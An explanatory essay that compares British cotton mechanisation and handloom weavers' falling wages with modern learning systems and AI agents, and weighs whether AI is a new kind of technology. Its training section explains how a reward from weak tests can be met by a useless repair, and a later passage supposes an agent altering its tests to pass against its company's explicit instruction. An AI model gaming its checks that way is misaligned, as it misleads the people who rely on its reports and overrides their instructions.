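# Are AI systems a new kind of technology? Textile mechanisation, labour-saving machines and systems that learn

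## The textile machines and the learning systems being compared

Between about 1760 and 1840, British cotton manufacturers mechanised the spinning of yarn and then the weaving of cloth. Mechanising a job here means having a machine supply the force and repeated movements that a worker used to supply. Cotton was a small cottage trade at the start of the period, but by the early 1830s it made up about 47 per cent of British exports (Munro, 2012, *The Industrial Revolution in Consumer Goods*). This episode has become the usual example in arguments about machines and work, and people now apply it to artificial intelligence (AI). The economists Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, look at the cotton weavers of the 1810s to ask what AI may do to workers today.

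The AI in these arguments is mostly learning systems. A learning system is a program whose behaviour comes mainly from training on data or from trial and reward, and only slightly from hand-written rules. Power looms and learning systems both do work that people used to do, but they come to do it in very different ways. The value of the historical example depends on how much that difference matters.

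### From raw cotton to cloth

Raw cotton is a tangle of short fibres. Workers cleaned it, carded it (combed it between wire brushes) and drew it out into a roving, a thick, barely twisted strand. Spinning then turned the roving into yarn. Munro divides spinning into three operations: drafting, which draws the fibres out; twisting, which binds them and gives the yarn its strength; and winding the yarn onto a spindle. The trade measured fineness by the "count", the number of 840-yard hanks that weigh one pound, so a high count means a thin yarn.

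Weaving needs two sets of yarn, the warp and the weft. The warp runs the length of the cloth, stretched between two rollers on the loom. The weaver presses a treadle to part the warp threads, sends a shuttle carrying the weft through the gap, and beats the new thread up against the finished cloth. The warp takes most of the strain. Cotton yarn from English spinning wheels was too weak to use as warp, so the "cottons" of early eighteenth-century Lancashire were mostly fustians, with a linen warp and a cotton weft.

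The old spinning wheel made one thread at a time. *Edward Baines on the Mechanization of Spinning, 1835* (Baines, 2017), an extract reprinted from a history published that year, describes a spinner who turned the wheel with one hand and drew out the cotton with the other. Yarn was so scarce that a weaver might walk three or four miles in a morning and call on five or six spinners to collect enough weft for the rest of the day.

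John Kay's fly-shuttle of the 1730s let a weaver drive the shuttle across the loom by plucking a cord. It nearly doubled his output, which made the yarn shortage worse wherever weavers adopted it. Historians used to say that the fly-shuttle prompted the invention of spinning machines. Munro calls this theory fallacious because inventors were already working on mechanical spinning before Kay's device appeared. But Baines dates the fly-shuttle's wide use among cotton weavers to about 1760, so although it came too late to explain the earliest spinning machines, it could have contributed to the later ones that succeeded.

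### What each machine took over and what it left

James Hargreaves, a weaver near Blackburn, built the spinning jenny in the mid-1760s. The spinner worked a single wheel that drove a row of spindles, and a sliding carriage drew out all the rovings together. The jenny reproduced the motions of the spinning wheel (draw out and twist, stop, wind on) on many spindles at once, sixteen in the patented version and a hundred or more in later ones. The spinner still supplied the power, controlled the draw and mended broken threads. The yarn was soft and suited only to weft.

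Richard Arkwright's water-frame, which he patented in 1769, spun the strong warp yarn that the jenny could not. It used rollers, as John Wyatt and Lewis Paul had tried to do in the 1730s. The roving passes between successive pairs of rollers, each turning faster than the last, so the rollers stretch it instead of a person's fingers. A spindle then twists and winds the yarn without a pause. According to Maw, Solar and colleagues (2022) in *After the great inventions*, a "spinner", usually a young woman, still attended to broken threads, and a child called a doffer replaced the bobbins. The economist Sydney Chapman wrote in 1904 that the jenny "simply multiplied human hands", whereas the water-frame took the place of skill.

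The two machines also differed in who could own one. A small jenny cost about 35 shillings in Lancashire in the 1770s and stood in a cottage. Baines explains that the water-frame and the carding engines that fed it needed more room than a cottage had, more power than a person could supply by hand, and a strongly built mill to bear their weight. Arkwright drove his first mill at Nottingham with horses, found this too expensive, and built a larger one at Cromford with a water wheel. He had no money of his own and relied on a friend from Preston, then a firm of bankers, and finally two partners who had already prospered in the stocking trade. In 1780, cotton spinners complained to a parliamentary committee that the jennies were in the hands of the poor and the patent machines generally in the hands of the rich.

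The complaint was accurate when they made it, but the division between cottage and factory machines shifted. Arkwright estimated in 1784 that a third of jennies already belonged to larger businesses, with an average of 74 spindles each, and domestic jennies fell quickly out of use from the late 1780s. Whether a machine stayed in the cottage depended as much on its size and price as on how it worked.

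Samuel Crompton's mule, finished in 1779, combined Arkwright's rollers with Hargreaves's moving carriage and spun fine, strong yarn fit for warp or weft. On the first mules one spinner worked the rollers, the spindles and the carriage by hand, and a child called a piecer joined broken threads. From the late 1790s a water wheel or steam engine drew the carriage out. The spinner still pushed it back while guiding the yarn onto the spindles, but could now run two mules side by side, pushing one carriage in while the engine drew the other out. An 1833 survey of 151 Lancashire factories counted 3,797 mule spinners. Their helpers, most of them children, were 7,157 piecers and 1,247 scavengers, who cleaned the machines.

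Richard Roberts's self-acting mule of 1825 took over the return of the carriage and the winding. This went some way beyond mechanisation towards automation, in which a machine regulates a task as well as performing it. A minder and piecers still tended the mule. *Reassessing Productivity and Technological Change in British Cotton Spinning*, a study of the accounts of fourteen firms, finds that the self-acting mule raised productivity mainly for coarser yarns, those with counts below 40.

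Weaving came later. Edmund Cartwright patented a power loom in 1785, but it moved so jerkily that it broke the warp or made poor cloth, and his factory failed. Other inventors spent the next four decades improving it. A working power loom parted the warp, threw the shuttle and beat up the weft, while the weaver refilled shuttles, tied broken ends and watched for faults. In the first decade of the nineteenth century, it ran hardly faster than a handloom. By the mid-1820s, according to figures Acemoglu and Johnson take from the historian David Landes, a boy with two power looms could make up to fifteen times as much cloth as a weaver at home.

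Watching the looms was skilled work. Inventions alone do not explain the growth of output per hour in nineteenth-century cotton weaving. In *More Machines, Better Machines…or Better Workers?*, Bessen (2012) attributed much of it to better workers, who spent less time monitoring each loom.

The Jacquard loom comes from a separate line of machines, built to weave patterned cloth. *Relax. Machines Already Took Our Jobs* (Weber, 2021) traces it to Basile Bouchon, who stored a pattern on punched paper tape in 1725. Jacques de Vaucanson and Joseph-Marie Jacquard refined the design, and Jacquard replaced the tape with stiff cards sewn into a chain. Each card controls one pass of the shuttle, and the mechanism lifts a particular group of warp threads only where the card has a hole. The loom thus took over the selection of threads, which had been intricate work requiring little strength, but people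 still had to draw the pattern and punch the holes.

### How much labour the spinning machines saved

An innovation is labour-saving if it lowers the labour needed for each unit of output. It may not lower the total demand for labour, since people may buy far more of a cheaper product. The figures that historians quote most often for cotton measure labour per unit, as the hours of work needed to spin 100 pounds. Acemoglu and Johnson take theirs from the historian Stanley Chapman. Munro prints the same series with somewhat later dates for two of the machines and adds a value for the self-actor.

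| Method | Hours per 100 lb | Date in Acemoglu and Johnson | Date in Munro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand spinning | over 50,000 | early 1700s | 18th century |
| Crompton's first mule | 2,000 | 1780 | 1779 |
| Mule with 100 spindles | 1,000 | about 1790 | 1798 |
| Mule with water or other power | 300 | about 1795 | 1800 |
| Roberts's self-acting mule | 135 | not given | 1825 |

The 25-fold saving that the table shows for the first mule is a misleading measure of what happened to English spinners. The 50,000-hour figure is for very fine yarn, of count 80, and is based on the pace of Indian hand spinners, because nobody in Britain spun cotton that fine before the mule. Maw and colleagues estimate that an English spinner at the wheel made about half a pound of coarse yarn a day. At twelve hours a day, 100 pounds would take about 2,400 hours.

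Their own estimates compare the length of yarn one worker made in a day, counting a child helper as half a worker. In the 1770s the jenny raised this about threefold over the hand wheel, the mule fivefold and the water-frame a little over sixfold. A machine with sixteen spindles did not make sixteen times as much yarn as the wheel, because none of the new machines spun more than two hanks a day on each spindle, against eight on the wheel. Each spindle made less partly because the machines spun finer yarn and partly because they handled the fibre less deftly than fingers did, so threads broke and somebody had to stop and mend them.

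Most of the labour saving came later, from improvements to existing machines. By the early 1830s a worker on power-assisted mules made roughly a hundred times as much yarn as a hand spinner. Between the 1790s and the 1830s, the average number of spindles per mule rose by 76 per cent, mules per worker by 39 per cent, and yarn per spindle by 140 per cent. The well-known series is therefore about right on the size of the change over sixty years, but for ordinary yarn it overstates how suddenly the change came.

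### How a learning system comes to do a task

Suppose a program adds up a list of numbers and divides the total by how many there are. It works unless the list is empty, in which case it divides by zero and crashes.

A programmer who wants a machine to fix such faults can write a procedure that finds every place where a program divides by the length of a list and inserts a check that the list is not empty. Anyone who reads the procedure can tell what it will do to a given file. It will fix only this kind of fault, wherever it occurs, just as a chain of Jacquard cards weaves only the pattern its maker punched.

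With a learning system, the programmer starts from a very general formula and leaves some of its numbers, called parameters, unset. The formula is usually a neural network, a long sequence of simple arithmetical steps, and large systems have many billions of parameters. In a language model, a learning system that produces text piece by piece, the formula takes in the text so far and gives a probability for every possible next piece. Multiplying the probabilities of the successive pieces in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer, written *p*(*y* | *x*; *θ*), where *x* is the faulty program, *y* is a possible repair and *θ* stands for all the parameters. At first the parameters are random and the proposed repairs are gibberish.

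Training also needs an objective, a score for the training procedure to raise. One way to get such a score is from examples. Engineers collect faulty programs together with the repairs that human programmers made, and the objective is the average of log *p*(*y* | *x*; *θ*) over these pairs. If the system gives the human repair a probability of 0.1, the pair scores about −2.3; at 0.9 it scores about −0.1. The training procedure calculates, for every parameter at once, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the score, and shifts each one a little in the better direction:

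*θ*(new) = *θ*(old) + *η* × (slope of the score at *θ*(old))

Here *η* is a small number that sets the size of the step. After very many steps, the system tends to propose the sort of repair a programmer would make, even for faults that are not in the collection. No line in the system corresponds to the rule about empty lists.

Training by reward does not use the human repair. The system produces, say, twenty attempts at repairing the faulty program, and a computer runs each one against a set of tests. Each attempt earns 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. If three pass, the training procedure adjusts the parameters to make attempts like those three more probable. The objective is now the average reward, and the system may reach it by a method that no engineer demonstrated or thought of.

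The result then depends on what the tests measure. If they check only that the program no longer crashes, a repair that reports an error on an empty list earns 1, but so does one that makes the program return zero for every list. The objective can therefore differ from what the designers want. A pattern-maker using the same method would grade finished cloth instead of punching cards, and anything he overlooked in grading could turn up in the pattern.

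An AI agent is a learning system that pursues a goal over many steps, using software tools and choosing each step itself instead of following an order that someone has written down. Its user might write only that the wages program crashes at the end of the month and needs fixing. The agent replies with a request for an action, such as opening a file. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the text the agent receives next. The agent may form a plan, search the code for the faulty division, make a change, run the tests, see that one fails, and try something else. In most present systems the parameters stay fixed during the job, and the agent adjusts because the record of the job keeps growing. People decide which tools it may use and when it must stop, and someone has to judge the repair.

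### Two separate questions

Weber suggests that people who lose their work to a machine care little whether it was a mechanised loom, a digital computer or a modern learning system, and that it may be more useful to look at which human roles a technology replaces than at how it replaces them. That is a sensible starting point for asking whether the economic models that explain labour-saving machines still apply, but it does not address whether the machine is still subordinate to the people who design and own it. People rarely had to separate these two questions for textile machines, but the answers can differ for learning systems.

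Suppose a software company gives its repairs to an AI agent. Repairs become cheap, customers order more software, and the programmers spend their days deciding what programs should do and checking the results. An economist could explain this with the same reasoning that explains why cheap machine-spun yarn made work for handloom weavers in the 1780s. The same agent might alter its tests to make them pass, against the company's explicit instruction. The economic models would still apply, even though the machine would not be fully subordinate.

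If AI agents could learn each new kind of work as it appeared, and do it for less than a person needs to live on, programmers who moved to new work would find agents already doing it. A model that relies on new work to restore the demand for labour would then fail, even if the agents always followed instructions and their owners could inspect, stop or sell them at will. The economist David Ricardo, who was thinking of machines that did exactly what their owners wanted, described the extreme case in a private letter in 1821, writing that if machinery could do all the work that labour did, there would be no demand for labour.

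## What would make AI a new kind of technology

Ricardo's imagined machine differed from a spinning mule only in how much work it could do, yet it would have overturned the expectation that workers who lose one job can find another. A big enough difference of degree can therefore become a difference of kind. One way to tell the two apart is to check whether the models, or simplified accounts, that people use to predict a technology's effects can accommodate a new machine with only a change of figures. If a model gives wrong answers whatever figures people put in, the machine differs from earlier ones in kind and not just in degree.

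A technology is new in kind only relative to a particular model used to reason about it. A horse eats the produce of several acres, so someone in 1700 could estimate how much power a country might have from the land it could spare for fodder. A stronger breed of horse changed the figures in that calculation, but a coal-burning steam engine made the calculation itself wrong, because its fuel took up hardly any farmland. A mill owner deciding whether to buy an engine could still compare its cost with the value of its work, as he did with horses. AI may likewise be new for some purposes and familiar for others.

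### Four criteria and four machines

People who think AI is a new kind of technology usually argue that it has an unusually wide range of uses, learns its behaviour, chooses its own intermediate steps, or helps make its own successors. The table compares three earlier machines and an AI agent of 2026 on these four features. One of the three, the stored-program computer, keeps its instructions in the same memory as its data, so loading a new program in effect turns it into a different machine. The first one ran in Manchester in 1948, and AI agents run on later computers of the same kind.

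| Criterion | Power loom | Steam engine | Stored-program computer | AI agent in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad use | No | Yes, but only after many decades | Yes | Yes, for work done through software |
| Learned behaviour | No | No | Only if it runs a learning program | Yes |
| Choice of intermediate steps | No | No | In some programs, from options that programmers define | Yes, within limits that people set |
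| Part in making successors | Very little | Yes, by powering workshops | Yes, in design and programming | Yes, including some of the research |

### Breadth of use

Economists call a technology with very wide effects a general-purpose technology. *Artificial Intelligence's New Clothes?* (Vannuccini and Prytkova, 2021) summarises the most common definition, which Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg gave in 1995: many industries can use the technology, it keeps improving quickly, and it encourages inventions in the industries that use it. These properties can reinforce one another. Better steam engines made it worthwhile to design machinery for them, and the buyers of that machinery paid for better engines. This mutual dependence can also hold a technology back if its makers wait for customers while customers wait for it to improve.

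The power loom was not a general-purpose technology because it could only weave. The steam engine became one slowly. Thomas Newcomen built the first practical engine in 1712 to pump water out of mines, according to Roots of Progress' *Big tech transitions are slow* (2024), and engines that could turn a mill's shafts smoothly arrived only in the 1780s.

Vannuccini and Prytkova argued in 2021 that AI does not fit the definition, partly because a neural network was tied to one task, such as recognising images or playing a game. That is no longer true, because a single language model can draft a contract, translate it and repair a program. Their other argument, which has held up better, is that a factory can buy an electric motor and install it, whereas AI depends on algorithms, computing power and data, each with its own suppliers and rules. They therefore prefer to call AI a large technical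 system, a term historians of technology use for networks such as the telephone system.

Having many uses does not by itself make AI a new kind of technology, because steam power, electricity and computers had many uses too. It does make the power loom a poor comparison for AI. A weaver who lost his living to the loom could look for work that no loom could do. He would have had less choice if the same machine could also dig, carry and keep accounts.

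### Learned behaviour

The makers of a power loom fixed its movements in its gears and levers. A steam engine could regulate its own speed with a governor, a pair of spinning weights that closed the steam valve as the engine sped up, but an engineer had set how far the valve moved at each speed. Most computer programs also follow rules that someone wrote, but some early ones could learn. Arthur Samuel of IBM reported in 1959 that a computer could learn to play draughts better than the person who had programmed it. Machine learning is therefore much older than today's AI, although for decades it worked well only on narrow problems.

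At least one good economic model of computers fails for systems that learn. David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane argued in 2003 that computers replace people in routine tasks, meaning tasks that a programmer can reduce to explicit rules, and help people with most other mental work. This explained fairly well why computers took over so much bookkeeping and filing. Autor and his colleagues listed legal writing and medical diagnosis among the tasks where computers would mainly help. Nobody has since written down the rules for a good legal argument, but a language model trained on many legal documents can draft one. Such models may still turn out mostly to help lawyers, but economists can no longer predict this from the absence of written rules.

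Legislators have also had to decide how AI differs from ordinary software. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates "with varying levels of autonomy", may adapt after deployment, and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Autonomy means some independence from human involvement. Because adaptation is optional, a language model whose parameters stay fixed after training still counts. Inference is the main criterion, and the Act's preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people, so the definition covers neither a power loom nor a conventional payroll program.

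The Act's legal boundary only roughly follows the distinction between learned and hand-written behaviour. The preamble includes systems that reason from knowledge encoded by human experts, yet the European Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude a chess program that searches through possible moves and scores them with a hand-written formula. Both can produce answers that nobody wrote down in advance, so it is hard to see a technical reason for treating them differently. A somewhat arbitrary line is enough to determine which products carry legal duties, so the line in the Act is weak evidence that AI is a natural category of its own.

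### Choice of intermediate steps

A power loom repeats one cycle, and an ordinary program takes one of the branches its programmer wrote. Chess programs have more freedom. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, chose its moves by searching through positions no programmer had looked at. But its programmers had given it the rules for every legal move and an exact definition of winning. An AI agent that can write and run programs has no complete list of possible actions. If none of its tools can convert a file, it can write one that can.

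People commonly supervise a machine by checking its procedure before it starts. A company that uses an AI agent can approve the goal, the tools and the limits in advance, but not every step, because the agent chooses its steps as it works. This sets agents apart from earlier machines, but managers have always faced the same difficulty with employees, and some of what they know about delegating work may carry over. How much carries over depends on whether agents make the same sorts of mistakes as people.

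### Machines that help to make their successors

Machines were already helping to make better machines when the mule was new. Henry Maudslay's screw-cutting lathe of about 1800 used a long, accurate screw to guide its cutter, so it could cut other accurate screws for use in more lathes. Richard Roberts, who built the self-acting mule, also built a planing machine in 1817 that cut flat metal surfaces. Such tools made machinery cheaper and more exact, but people still worked out what to build. Computers later took on part of the design work, and engineers now use them to lay out chips for new computers.

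Some inventions change the way people invent. In a 1957 study, the economist Zvi Griliches called hybrid corn "the invention of a method of inventing". Breeders fertilised corn plants with their own pollen for several generations to get uniform lines, then crossed the lines to find high-yielding hybrids. A hybrid that did well in Iowa might do badly in Alabama, so breeders had to repeat the work for each region. This was one reason farmers in the South got good hybrids years later than farmers in Iowa.

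Iain Cockburn, Rebecca Henderson and Scott Stern applied Griliches's idea to AI in a 2018 working paper. They compared learning systems to optical lenses, which were useful in spectacles but also changed science through the microscope and telescope. A neural network that finds patterns in large collections of data might likewise change research in many fields. They found a marked shift in publications and patents after 2009 towards learning systems and their applications. This is good evidence that researchers had taken up the method, but it does not measure how many more discoveries they made with it.

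Hybrid corn could not improve the breeders' methods, whereas AI can work on the research that produces better AI. Whether progress then speeds up depends on two quantities. Suppose each doubling of a system's ability makes research *r* times as fast, but the next doubling needs *d* times as much research because the easier improvements are gone. If one doubling takes a time *T*, the next takes:

*T*(next) = *T* × *d* / *r*

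If *d* is 2 and *r* is 1.5, a first doubling that takes 12 months is followed by one that takes 16 months and another that takes about 21. Progress slows even though the machines are speeding up research. If *d* is 1.5 and *r* is 2, the two doublings after the first take 9 months and just under 7, and in theory any number of doublings would fit into four years. In practice, shortages of chips or electricity would eventually slow progress. But once *r* is larger than *d*, the difference is one of kind rather than degree, and a forecast that projects the old pace forward will be badly wrong.

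### How much AI contributes to AI research

In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published figures on Claude's role in its AI research and development. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "leads" 26 per cent of this work, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Leads" means that AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. This is AL4 on a scale that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part in the work, to AL5, where it works without any person involved. None of the work that Anthropic measured had reached AL5.

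Anthropic compiled these figures from its own records, including internal messages, and used its own models to do the rating. They also measure how much of the work Claude leads, which is different from how much faster the work gets done. The company had said in June that Claude wrote 80 per cent of its code, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of the code had then become the bottleneck. This is an example of Amdahl's law. If a share *p* of a job becomes *s* times as fast, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of:

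1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p* / *s*)

If a machine does half of a job ten times as fast, the whole job gets done only about 1.8 times as fast. No machine could make the whole job more than twice as fast without taking over some of the other half.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best outside check on Anthropic's pace. METR, a Californian non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Employees who used the most capable internal model believed it made them about 12 times as productive. The two figures cover different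 periods, but such a large gap suggests that employees overestimate how much AI helps them, or that the work AI cannot yet speed up slows overall progress.

Estimates of the acceleration vary. The system card, or safety document, that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 5.5 in September found no sustained doubling of pace. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports the card's estimate as a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, and explains that METR's higher figure includes newer models that Anthropic has used internally but not released. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR's result ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and that including other companies' models lowers it to 1.4.

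METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current speed-up to AI. Outsiders cannot easily check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions by saying that the details could help other companies go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints his statement, in which he also noted METR's conclusion that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

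Under human direction, AI is therefore probably speeding up AI research at one leading company by more than machine tools alone could explain. One year of faster progress is not enough to tell whether *r* has overtaken *d*. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year, so forecasters have less reason than before to assume a steady pace.

### Which criterion each position relies on

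In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor deny that AI needs a category of its own. They accept that it is broad and general-purpose, and compare it to electricity and the internet, which also transformed society. Their premise is that AI affects society only when people use it, and they expect adoption to take decades. They add in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that many limits on AI's power lie outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. They therefore do not consider AI's role in building its successors decisive.

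They also wrote that the field was nowhere close to AI that improves itself, but conceded in a footnote that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if this happened. METR's findings make it harder to defend the claim that self-improving AI is nowhere close. The premise about outside limits is easier to defend, because models can improve quickly at Anthropic while hospitals and courts change slowly. That premise would weaken if AI systems could also do most of the work of getting hospitals and courts to adapt.

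Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans think large models are something new, but of a different kind from steam and electricity. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), they liken the models to print, markets and bureaucracies. A market price condenses what many buyers and sellers know into one number, and a large model condenses an enormous body of human writing into something people can query and rearrange. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application draws indirectly on what thousands of earlier applicants wrote.

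This position relies on learned behaviour, especially the models' learning from people, and plays down the choice of intermediate steps. Farrell and colleagues argue that intelligent agents act on a changing world, revise their picture of it and form new goals, and that making large models bigger will not give them these abilities. AI agents now do some of this, such as changing their plan after a failed test. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, still call it a category error to regard large models as self-motivated agents in the making. The word "self-motivated" makes their claim easier to defend, because an agent that chooses its own steps may still be pursuing a goal that someone else set.

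The philosopher Matteo Pasquinelli sees more continuity with the factory. In *The Eye of the Master* (2023), he argues that machines copy a division of labour that people have already organised. One of his main examples is Charles Babbage, who designed calculating engines in the 1820s and 1830s. Babbage drew on the work of Gaspard de Prony, who had produced mathematical tables in France by splitting calculations into additions and subtractions that people with little mathematical training could do. In Pasquinelli's view, AI extends this by extracting patterns from the recorded work and behaviour of very large numbers of people.

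Pasquinelli accepts that AI learns but denies that learning is a break with the past. His argument fits a system trained on human translations or labelled photographs. It fits less well with AlphaGo Zero, which the company DeepMind described in 2017. The program learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without any record of human games, and became stronger than the versions that had learned from people. People still supplied the rules and decided what counted as winning, but the program had no existing division of labour to copy.

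The philosopher Luciano Floridi thinks AI is a new form of agency. In a 2023 article he argued that AI can act successfully towards a goal without being intelligent, so it is a mistake to judge it by how closely its thinking resembles ours. His view relies on AI's ability to learn behaviour and choose intermediate steps. In 2004 he and J. W. Sanders had proposed that an agent is something that responds to its surroundings, can change its state without an outside prompt, and can change the rules by which it does so. This definition avoids difficult questions about consciousness and motives. But Samuel's draughts program of 1959 arguably met all three conditions, so by this definition artificial agency is nearly as old as the computer, and today's agents are new only in how much they can do.

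## What mechanisation did to spinners and weavers

When machines took over spinning in the British textile industry, cheap yarn created a boom in hand weaving. A generation later, weaving was mechanised too, and the handloom weavers fell into poverty, with no similar boom to help them. The two episodes suggest opposite lessons about machines and work, but accounts of both tend to leave out the women who had spun by hand, although they outnumbered the weavers.

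### The hand spinners

Spinning was probably Britain's largest employment outside farming in 1770. Ben Schneider estimates in *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology* that about 700,000 people spun, or 8 per cent of the population. Nearly all were women and children spinning wool, flax or cotton at home. His earlier paper, *Technological unemployment in the British industrial revolution*, estimated that up to 20 per cent of women and children spun. Few spinners did this work all year. Women could fit it around the harvest, so it mattered most in the months when farmers had no work for them.

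Machines replaced hand spinning first in cotton and later in wool and flax. *The Industrial Revolution*, an older economic history, collects local reports of this uneven change. At Barnstaple and Ottery St Mary, spinners were worried about jennies by 1791, but their trade had not noticeably suffered. At Pucklechurch, machines were driving out the less skilled spinners, and the others had to make finer thread. Because employers paid by the pound, finer thread meant more work for the same money.

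No government counted the unemployed in this period, so Schneider used more than 200 written sources, including three large surveys. Around 1770 the farming writer Arthur Young found spinning in more than half of the places he described. In 1797 Frederick Eden found only a handful of places where women had little or only seasonal work. But when the Poor Law Commission surveyed parishes in 1834, 34 per cent of the 1,563 that replied reported little or irregular work for women, and another 14 per cent reported none.

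The Commission may have heard from poorer places than Young visited, so Schneider also compared parishes that appear in both surveys. Around 1770, more than 40 per cent of these had spinning, and only one lacked regular work for women. By 1834 none reported spinning, and half reported little or irregular work for women. Population growth and changes in farming may explain some of this, but several parishes cited the loss of spinning without being asked about it.

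The new spinning factories could not have employed most of these women. In 1851 textile factories employed less than 1 per cent of the population, and more than half of their workers were men and boys. Schneider infers that about 7.5 per cent of the population would have had to find a different kind of work. Some did, but the number who did not is unknown. In *Stranded spinsters*, Jane Humphries and Schneider suggest that historians neglected the spinners because most of them were women and children using simple equipment at home.

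Historians also disagree about how much hand spinners earned. The economic historian Robert Allen argues that their rising pay in the mid-eighteenth century made it worthwhile to invent spinning machines in Britain. Humphries and Schneider (2019), in *Spinning the Industrial Revolution*, dispute this, citing wage records which suggest that spinning paid poorly and that wages rose little before the spinning jenny. Allen (2020), in *Spinning their wheels*, replied that their data were little help in judging the incentive to mechanise, and offered new evidence for his own estimates. The dispute is mainly about why Britain mechanised first. Even if spinning paid poorly, the income could matter a great deal to a family with no other earnings in winter.

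### Cheap yarn and the weavers' boom

Handloom weavers were the main workers to gain from machine-made yarn. Acemoglu and Johnson date the weavers' golden age to about 1780 to 1800, when a weaver reportedly earned 40 shillings for a four-day week. Weaving was easy to learn, needed little equipment and could be done at home, so it attracted many newcomers, including former spinners. Farm labourers also took up weaving, and according to *The Industrial Revolution*, farmers could get the workers they needed only by raising wages.

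The historians J. L. and Barbara Hammond, whom Acemoglu and Johnson quote, wrote that workers stopped attacking spinning machinery after riots in 1779 because the growing trade soon employed anyone the machines displaced. Many economists of the time concluded that other machines would do workers just as little harm. This account may fit Lancashire cotton, but it does not fit Britain as a whole. In 1820 the entire cotton industry, including handloom weavers, employed about half as many people as hand spinning had in 1770, and many of those cotton workers were men. A woman who had spun wool in a Suffolk village gained nothing from high weaving pay in Bolton unless she moved there.

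The boom also helped bring about its own end. Allen (2018) argues in *The hand-loom weaver and the power loom* that weavers' high earnings in the 1790s increased the savings from replacing them, which made power looms profitable while they were still fairly inefficient. If weavers had earned less, manufacturers would not have bought power looms until inventors had improved them.

### The fall in weavers' pay

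Britain had an estimated 2,400 power looms in 1813, 14,150 in 1820 and at least 100,000 by 1833. The statistician George Wood compiled the employment figures in the table in 1910 from earlier sources, and Acemoglu and Johnson reprint his series. The last column is the sum of his figures for factory workers and handloom weavers.

| Year | Power looms | Factory weavers | All factory workers | Handloom weavers | All cotton workers |
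|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1788 | none in wide use | no data | 60,000 | 108,000 | 168,000 |
| 1806 | no data | few | 90,000 | 184,000 | 274,000 |
| 1813 | 2,400 | 3,000 | 107,000 | 212,000 | 319,000 |
| 1820 | 14,150 | 11,000 | 126,000 | 240,000 | 366,000 |
| 1833 | at least 100,000 | 75,000 | 208,000 | 213,000 | 421,000 |
| 1850 | no data | no data | 331,000 | 40,000 | 371,000 |
| 1862 | no data | no data | 452,000 | 3,000 | 455,000 |

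These numbers are rougher than they look. Wood gives 240,000 handloom weavers for every year he lists from 1820 to 1831, which suggests a repeated estimate. Baines, writing at the time, estimated 250,000 for 1834, while Wood gives only 188,000 for 1835. The historian Duncan Bythell, who also warned about the quality of the early data, thought a peak of 200,000 to 250,000 was reasonable.

Wood's wage series is in old pence, of which 12 made a shilling and 240 made a pound. A handloom weaver's average weekly pay fell from 240 pence in 1806 to 99 in 1820, while a factory worker's went from 121 to 124. Weighting each group's pay by its number of workers gives the average for the whole industry:

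1806: (184,000 × 240 + 90,000 × 121) / 274,000 ≈ 201 pence

1820: (240,000 × 99 + 126,000 × 124) / 366,000 ≈ 108 pence

Acemoglu and Johnson report averages of 200 and 108 pence, but they give total employment in 1820 as 336,000. Wood's two groups add up to 366,000, and dividing by 336,000 would give an average of 117 pence instead of 108. The 336,000 is therefore probably a misprint that did not affect their calculation.

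Virtually the whole decline in the average came from lower pay for weaving at home, not from workers moving into lower-paid factory jobs. Handloom weavers made up about two-thirds of the workforce in both years, and if their pay had stayed at 240 pence, the 1820 average would still have been about 200.

Employers paid weavers by the piece, so weekly earnings also depended on how much cloth a weaver made. Weavers seem to have worked longer as rates fell. By the 1830s people commonly described them as working 14 to 16 hours a day, six days a week, so their hourly pay had fallen even more than their weekly pay. Near Colne in Lancashire, a family of six could earn 52 shillings a week in 1814, about 23 in 1820 and 12 in 1833. Out of this the family paid more than 5 shillings for loom repairs, rent and similar costs in 1814, and still paid over 4 in 1833.

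Much of the evidence comes from inquiries that Parliament held in response to weavers' petitions for help, so witnesses had a reason to exaggerate. But the Hammonds found similar accounts from people who had little sympathy for the weavers, and the published piece rates for muslin at Bolton clearly fell after 1800.

The size of the fall from the golden age is less certain. Acemoglu and Johnson say that earnings, after allowing for prices, dropped to about a quarter of their peak. The parliamentary committee of 1835 calculated how many pounds of flour, oatmeal, potatoes or meat a weaver's weekly income could buy, and averaged the four amounts. The average fell from 281 pounds in 1797–1804 to 103 in 1818–1825, so weavers kept about 37 per cent of their earlier purchasing power. This measure is crude, because potatoes were so cheap that they account for nearly three-quarters of the 1797–1804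 total. By either estimate, a skilled worker's family had become very poor.

### How much of this was the power loom's doing

A large part of the collapse in weavers' pay happened too early for the power loom to have caused it, though Acemoglu and Johnson attribute the collapse mainly to the loom. The industry's average weekly pay had already fallen from 200 pence to 150 by 1815, more than half of the total fall up to 1820. Factory wages were nearly constant, so the weavers bore most of this decline.

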